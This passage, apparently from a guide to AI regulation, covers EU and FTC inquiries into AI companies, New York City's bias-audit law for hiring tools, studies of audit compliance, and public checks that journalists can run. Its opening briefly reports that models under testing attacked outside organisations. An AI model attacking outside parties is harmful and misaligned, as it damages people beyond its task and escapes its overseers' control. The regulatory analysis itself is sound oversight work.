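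The EU AI Office is questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on outside organisations during the summer. It found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which retells a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that most of the Act's duties apply to products on the EU market, and these models were being tested at the time.

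Enforcement is still at the questioning stage, and the Commission has announced no fine on a model provider. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups are pressing EU leaders to back full enforcement.

The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for firms that build on models. Brackenfold could use that channel if Wrenfield keeps refusing to say whether its training data included CVs. It should attach its request and the refusal, and cite the point in Annex XII it relies on.

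National enforcement is less advanced. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the date. The duties on chatbots and deepfakes apply regardless, but a candidate with a complaint may find no authority in her country ready to handle it. National authorities also cannot inspect hiring tools under the high-risk rules until December 2027.

#### The United States

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena it uses to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Each ran to more than 50 pages, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency wanted marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

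The marketing materials matter because the FTC has no general power over AI safety. It has to show that a company treated consumers unfairly or deceived them, and one way to do that is to find an internal document that contradicts an advertisement. For example, if Wrenfield advertises that outsiders test every model, the FTC can ask for the test reports.

On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies had also received demands. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

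A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its first demands, alleging that the company had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied law that requires publishing evidence about an AI system. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers that use an automated hiring tool must have a bias audit from the past year, publish information about the audit, and notify candidates.

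The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. The law sets no minimum result, so an employer could have used version 3.2 of Shortlist, with its ratio of 0.75 between the selection rates for women and men, as long as it published the figure. Other laws against discrimination would still apply.

#### The search for audits

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as if they were looking for a job. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer.

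| | Employers | Audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Most of the employers hire graduates, so the rates may differ for shops and warehouses. The students also didn't apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

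These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. There are at least seven possible reasons for finding nothing:

| Reason | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | Yes |
| It uses a tool that it believes the law does not cover | Yes, if it is right |
| It notifies candidates by email or post | Yes, but the audit results must still be on its website |
| It published the audit somewhere obscure | Doubtful, because the law requires a clear and conspicuous place |
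| It has never heard of the law | No |
| It is still waiting for an auditor | No, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit and decided not to publish it | No |

The second reason causes the most trouble. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose one shop gives Shortlist's score 40% of the weight, and the interview and references 30% each. Another gives the interview 40%, and the score and references 30% each. Only the first shop needs an audit, although both use the same software to rank applicants. Applicants cannot see the weights at either shop.

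Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer that publishes no audit is breaking the law. They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. Two others sent audits that the students had missed.

The published results also look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 ratios were below the 0.8 rule of thumb, but in a related study, auditors said that many hiring tools score below 0.8 and that some clients had paid for an audit but not published it.

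Employers have a financial reason to withhold an unfavorable ratio. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 over a year, while publishing a ratio of 0.75 could help a rejected applicant win a lawsuit for much more.

A published ratio above 0.8 can be wrong if data on sex or race are missing. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits from 44 reports and found that such gaps could often hide a ratio below 0.8. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9. It also selects 10 of 40 applicants whose sex is unknown. If all 40 are women, the tool selected 55 of 140 women, and the true ratio is 0.79.

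#### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the audit, which covered July 2023 to June 2025. City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

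The city relied on complaints, but few complaints could have reached it. When the auditors called the city's helpline about hiring tools, operators misrouted 75% of the calls. Applicants also seldom know that a tool ranked them or that the tool needed an audit, so fixing the helpline alone would not have solved the problem.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. It now has more money, more staff and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Its commissioner can also issue subpoenas, but Local Law 144 gives the department no power to demand evidence, so it is less certain how far those subpoenas apply to hiring decisions.

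#### Duties that outsiders can check

Outsiders can check compliance with a duty only if they can tell whom it covers. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to every tool that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how the employer uses the result. That would make some employers pay for audits of tools that barely affect applicants' chances.

A cheaper fix would be to require every large employer to publish a dated statement, even if it uses no tool, and to give the reason if it considers itself exempt. Failing to publish would then be a violation in itself, and a false statement would be easier to punish than a missing one. The city should also keep all audits in one register, because employers sometimes replace an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

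The EU has done part of this for high-risk systems by requiring providers that claim an exemption to register anyway. Its rules on models have the same weakness as New York's. A model without a training-data summary may still be lawful, for example because it went on the market before August 2025. The 46 missing summaries on the AI Accountability Lab's list are therefore worth asking the providers about, but they don't prove 46 violations. Compliance with SB 53 is no easier to check, because developers don't have to publish the training compute that determines whether the law covers them.

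### Checks that need only public material

A journalist, or an inspector who has not yet sent a request, can still test a good deal:

| Material | Check | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot | Open it in a private browser window, save the first screen, then ask whether it is a person | Probably a breach in the EU, unless the AI is obvious to everyone likely to use it |
| An image generator | Make a picture, download the original file and run it through the provider's detector | Good evidence of a fault, since nobody has had a chance to strip the mark |
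| A training-data summary | Compare the crawlers it names with a website's own server records | The summary may be incomplete, or someone may have imitated the crawler |
| A frontier model's system card | Look for SB 53's seven basic items, and write to the contact address | A breach only if the model is above the compute threshold |
| A New York bias audit | Check the date, recalculate the ratios and count the applicants with unknown sex or race | An audit over a year old is a breach if the employer still uses the tool |
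| The EU database, from December 2027 | Compare the registered purpose with the provider's sales pages | The provider may have assessed the tool for the wrong use |

Reviewers should save a dated copy of every page in a public web archive. Gerchick and colleagues had to drop one report from their data because it disappeared from its website before they had properly preserved it. Two reviewers should search separately and check with the company before publishing, since it may produce a document they both missed.

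The finding should claim no more than the search can support. Suppose the Chicago retailer opens a shop in New York. Here is a bad finding:

> The retailer is breaking Local Law 144.

A better one is:

On 3 and 4 December 2026, two of us each searched the retailer's website and its New York job adverts for 30 minutes and found no bias audit. The retailer told us that it uses Shortlist but needs no audit because it gives interviews more weight than the score. We could not check this.

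The journalist can send that finding to the city as a complaint. An official can then ask the retailer for the weights, and for the records of the last 50 people it hired.
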